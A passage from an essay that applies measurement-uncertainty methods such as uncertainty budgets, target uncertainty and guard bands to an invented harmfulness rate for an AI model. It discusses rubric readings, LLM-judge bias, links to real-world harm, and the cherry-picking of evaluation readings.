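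It is less clear whether we can treat readings as random at all. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompting strategies as a sample of those people commonly use, so that it can draw conclusions beyond those three. But Kishore holds that a rewording that adds a criterion produces a different instrument, and Messing also requires that all wordings measure the same construct. By that rule, our five readings are five measurands and don't belong in one facet, since each adds a criterion to the one before.

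That seems right for most purposes. Nobody drew the five readings at random from a list of all defensible ones, and no reading gives the average of 19%. But treating them as random is useful when comparing published rates from different developers, because it lets us estimate how far apart two developers' scores might be if each had read the rubric in its own way. For the same model and prompts, the difference would have a standard deviation of √2 × 6.2, or about 9 points.

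### A budget and a target

Metrologists would list the sources in an uncertainty budget. For the invented score, it might look like this:

| Source | Standard uncertainty | Basis | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of prompts | 1.5 points | 700 prompts | More prompts |
| Reading of the rubric | 6.2 points | Five readings | A more specific rubric |
| Inconsistency of the judge | 0.3 points | Repeated runs | More runs |
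| Choice of judge | Not estimated | Only one judge | Trying other judges |
| Combined | 6.4 points | The three estimated rows | |

Treating the second row as a minimum instead of a component would give 6.2 points, so the choice hardly matters here. The row without a number is also useful because it lets readers see that the total is probably too low.

JCGM also says a budget should include degrees of freedom, which indicate how much data an estimate rests on. Five readings give only four degrees of freedom. Even if the readings were a random sample from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation would run from about 4 to 18 points, so the estimate of 6.2 is rough.

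Whether 6.4 points is too much depends on what the score is for, so the developer needs a target uncertainty. Chemists have a whole guide to choosing one, Eurachem's *Setting and Using Target Uncertainty in Chemical Measurement*. Suppose the developer wants to tell a model with a 15% rate from one at the 20% limit, and decides that this requires a standard uncertainty of at most 2 points. Sampling 700 prompts already accounts for 1.5 points, which leaves

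√(2² − 1.5²) = 1.3 points

for everything else. The readings exceed that almost five times over. If the developer had not set a target before the test, it could look at the 6.4 points afterwards and decide that 7 was good enough.

To meet the target, the developer has to make the rubric more specific. Excluding insults and advice that could injure the user leaves rates of 12, 15 and 18%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. That is still above the target, so the developer must also specify whether minor crimes and incomplete instructions count. But a developer can meet any target by excluding more content, which risks the same construct underrepresentation as in the walking test for quality of life.

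### Keeping a margin from the limit

When a measured value is close to a limit, the true value may be on the other side. Metrologists handle this with a guard band, a margin between the limit and the measured value at which they accept or reject something. The standard guidance is JCGM 106, which OIML, the legal metrology organization, publishes as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). In one of its examples, police enforce a speed limit of 100 km/h with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue tickets only at 107 km/h or above.

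That margin protects the driver. A safety limit usually calls for a margin on the other side, and a common choice is two standard uncertainties. If the measured value has a normal distribution, the chance of accepting something that breaks the limit is then at most 2.3%. For the harmfulness score, the margin for sampling is 2 × 1.5 = 3 points, so the developer would release the model only if it scored 17% or less:

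| Measured rate | Probability that the true rate under the same reading is at most 20% | Decision with the guard band |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | Over 99.9% | Release |
| 15% | Over 99.9% | Release |
| 18% | 92% | Don't release |
| 22% | 10% | Don't release |
| 28% | Under 0.1% | Don't release |

The developer could widen the margin to cover the readings as well. Two combined standard uncertainties are 12.8 points, so it would release a model only if the model scored about 7% or less. It could also put a normal distribution around the mean of 19% and calculate a 56% probability that the model meets the limit.

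But it is hard to say what that 56% is a probability of. A driver either was or wasn't going faster than 100 km/h, and the radar leaves us unsure which. The model, however, meets the limit under three readings of "harmful" and breaks it under two. Even if we knew all five rates exactly, we still wouldn't know whether it "really" meets the limit. OIML restricts its procedures to quantities defined in enough detail to have "an essentially unique true value", and the harmfulness rate doesn't qualify until somebody picks a reading.

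Suppose a traffic law didn't specify whether "speed" meant the speed at one moment or the average over ten kilometres. A driver who briefly reached 110 km/h but averaged 95 would have broken the limit only under the first meaning. The legislators would have to specify which speed they meant, because neither a better radar nor a wider margin would settle the case.

The 20% limit also leaves the meaning of harm unspecified. Whoever chose it presumably had some idea of harm in mind, and it would be far worse for 20% of answers to contain instructions for serious crimes than for 20% to contain anything on the whole list. Whoever sets the limit should therefore state which meaning of harm it uses, and a guard band can then account for the sampling error.

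If people can't agree on a reading, the developer could promise to meet the limit under all of them. The model then has to pass under the broadest reading, and this one fails with a rate of 28%. This requirement is also a kind of safety margin, but it comes from disagreement about harm, so the developer should defend it as a policy rather than present it as a calculation of uncertainty. If the five rates had ranged from 2% to 6%, the model would have passed under every reading, and nobody would have needed to settle the definition for this decision.

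### Does any of the five rates predict harm?

None of these intervals covers the possibility that the rates have little to do with harm in use. One way to investigate is to compare scores with what happens after release. Suppose that four models are in use and that investigators have traced crimes and injuries back to conversations with them. These figures are invented too:

| Model | Narrowest reading | Broadest reading | Average of the two | Confirmed harms per million conversations |
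|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 12% | 28% | 20% | 9 |
| X | 6% | 35% | 20.5% | 4 |
| Y | 15% | 20% | 17.5% | 12 |
| Z | 9% | 31% | 20% | 6 |

The narrowest reading puts the models in the right order, and the broadest reverses it. The average over readings is nearly the same for all four models and is lowest for Y, which does the most harm. Reporting only the average would therefore have hidden the one useful rate.

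Four models are too few to prove much. A useless reading would put them in the right order by chance one time in 24, and trying five readings gives that several opportunities to happen. The comparison may also be biased against the broadest reading. People seldom report insults to anyone who investigates crimes and injuries, so the count of confirmed harms itself uses a narrow definition of harm.

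Harm in use also depends on what people ask. If one conversation in 1,000 resembles the test prompts, a rate of 12% implies about 120 harmful answers per million conversations, and 28% implies about 280. If one in 100 does, the figures are 1,200 and 2,800. Uncertainty about how people use the model can therefore matter more than the choice of reading. The developer can reduce this uncertainty by examining a sample of real conversations.

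A bias in the judge could also affect all five rates at once. Kishore made the simulated AI judges favour long answers. Their combined scores still correlated 0.88 with those of human raters, and the judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. The bias became visible only when Kishore compared each answer's length with the gap between the AI and human scores. For every 9.5 extra words, the AI judges added about 0.23 points more than people did, on a 0-to-5 scale. Similarly, if our judge overlooks harmful answers that begin with an apology, all five rates could be too low without being any further apart.

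So what Kane would call the argument from score to use needs evidence at several steps: that the judge responds to the content of an answer, that the prompts resemble real requests, that people can act on the answers, and that models with higher rates do more harm.

### What a complete report would contain

A short statement for readers in a hurry could be: "Under our rubric, which counts instructions for serious and minor crimes, 18% of 700 answers were harmful (standard error 1.5 points). Other defensible readings gave 12 to 28%. We don't know whether any of these rates predicts harm in use." The full report would need more:

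- the decision that the score is for, with the target uncertainty and the rule for deciding, both dated before the test
- the full rubric, the reading behind the main rate and the reasons for choosing it
- the rate under every other reading that the evaluators considered, including those they rejected
- where the prompts came from and which real requests they represent
- an uncertainty budget for the main reading, with the spread between readings stated separately
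- the judge's exact version and instructions, and how often it wrongly flags or wrongly passes an answer
- any evidence that connects the rate with harm, or a statement that there is none
- the ratings of individual answers

Stating the spread separately is better than publishing a single figure of 6.4 points. Someone who accepts the main reading has no reason to add uncertainty from readings they reject, and someone who prefers another reading can look up its rate. Messing similarly advises reporting the effect of fixed choices, such as the scoring method, alongside the main estimate.

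A reliability coefficient can't replace the judge's error rates. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check science answers against lists of ten claims that each answer might contain. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the correct verdicts, so the low figure mostly reflected the set of answers. The error rates showed that the judge was too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Almost a third of its errors came from five of the 130 checklist items, and those five could be rewritten.

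One objection is that evaluators can choose the readings that give the result they want. If the developer leaves out the broadest reading, the mean falls to 17% and the standard deviation to 4.3 points, which makes the model look safer and the score more certain. Someone who wants to discredit the score could add a far-fetched reading that gives 45%, which raises the standard deviation to 12 points.

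A developer could also try many readings and publish only the best result. If scores across readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6.2 points, the lowest of five will average about 7 points below the mean, and the lowest of 20 about 12. This kind of selection already happens with models. Messing cites evidence that 27 private variants of Llama 4 were on Chatbot Arena before its launch, and that only the best score was published.

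Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, describe the same danger in economics, where researchers can now use AI to draft many plausible rubrics for one concept with almost no effort. They call it "p-hacking in the form of measurement choice", after the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. They want researchers to commit to explicit criteria, have people carefully label a random sample by those criteria, and use the sample to correct the AI's errors. This works well against a biased judge, but it doesn't test whether the rubric is a good one. They rely on theory and knowledge of the subject to choose the rubric.

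The objection is a good reason not to let the developer write the list alone. Somebody else could write it before anyone sees the rates, starting from rubrics that other evaluators already use and giving a reason for each reading they leave out. Critics who still think a reading is missing can apply it themselves and publish a sixth rate, if they can see the answers. But at least 84 of these answers contain complete instructions for serious crimes, so the developer may have to show them only to critics it has vetted.
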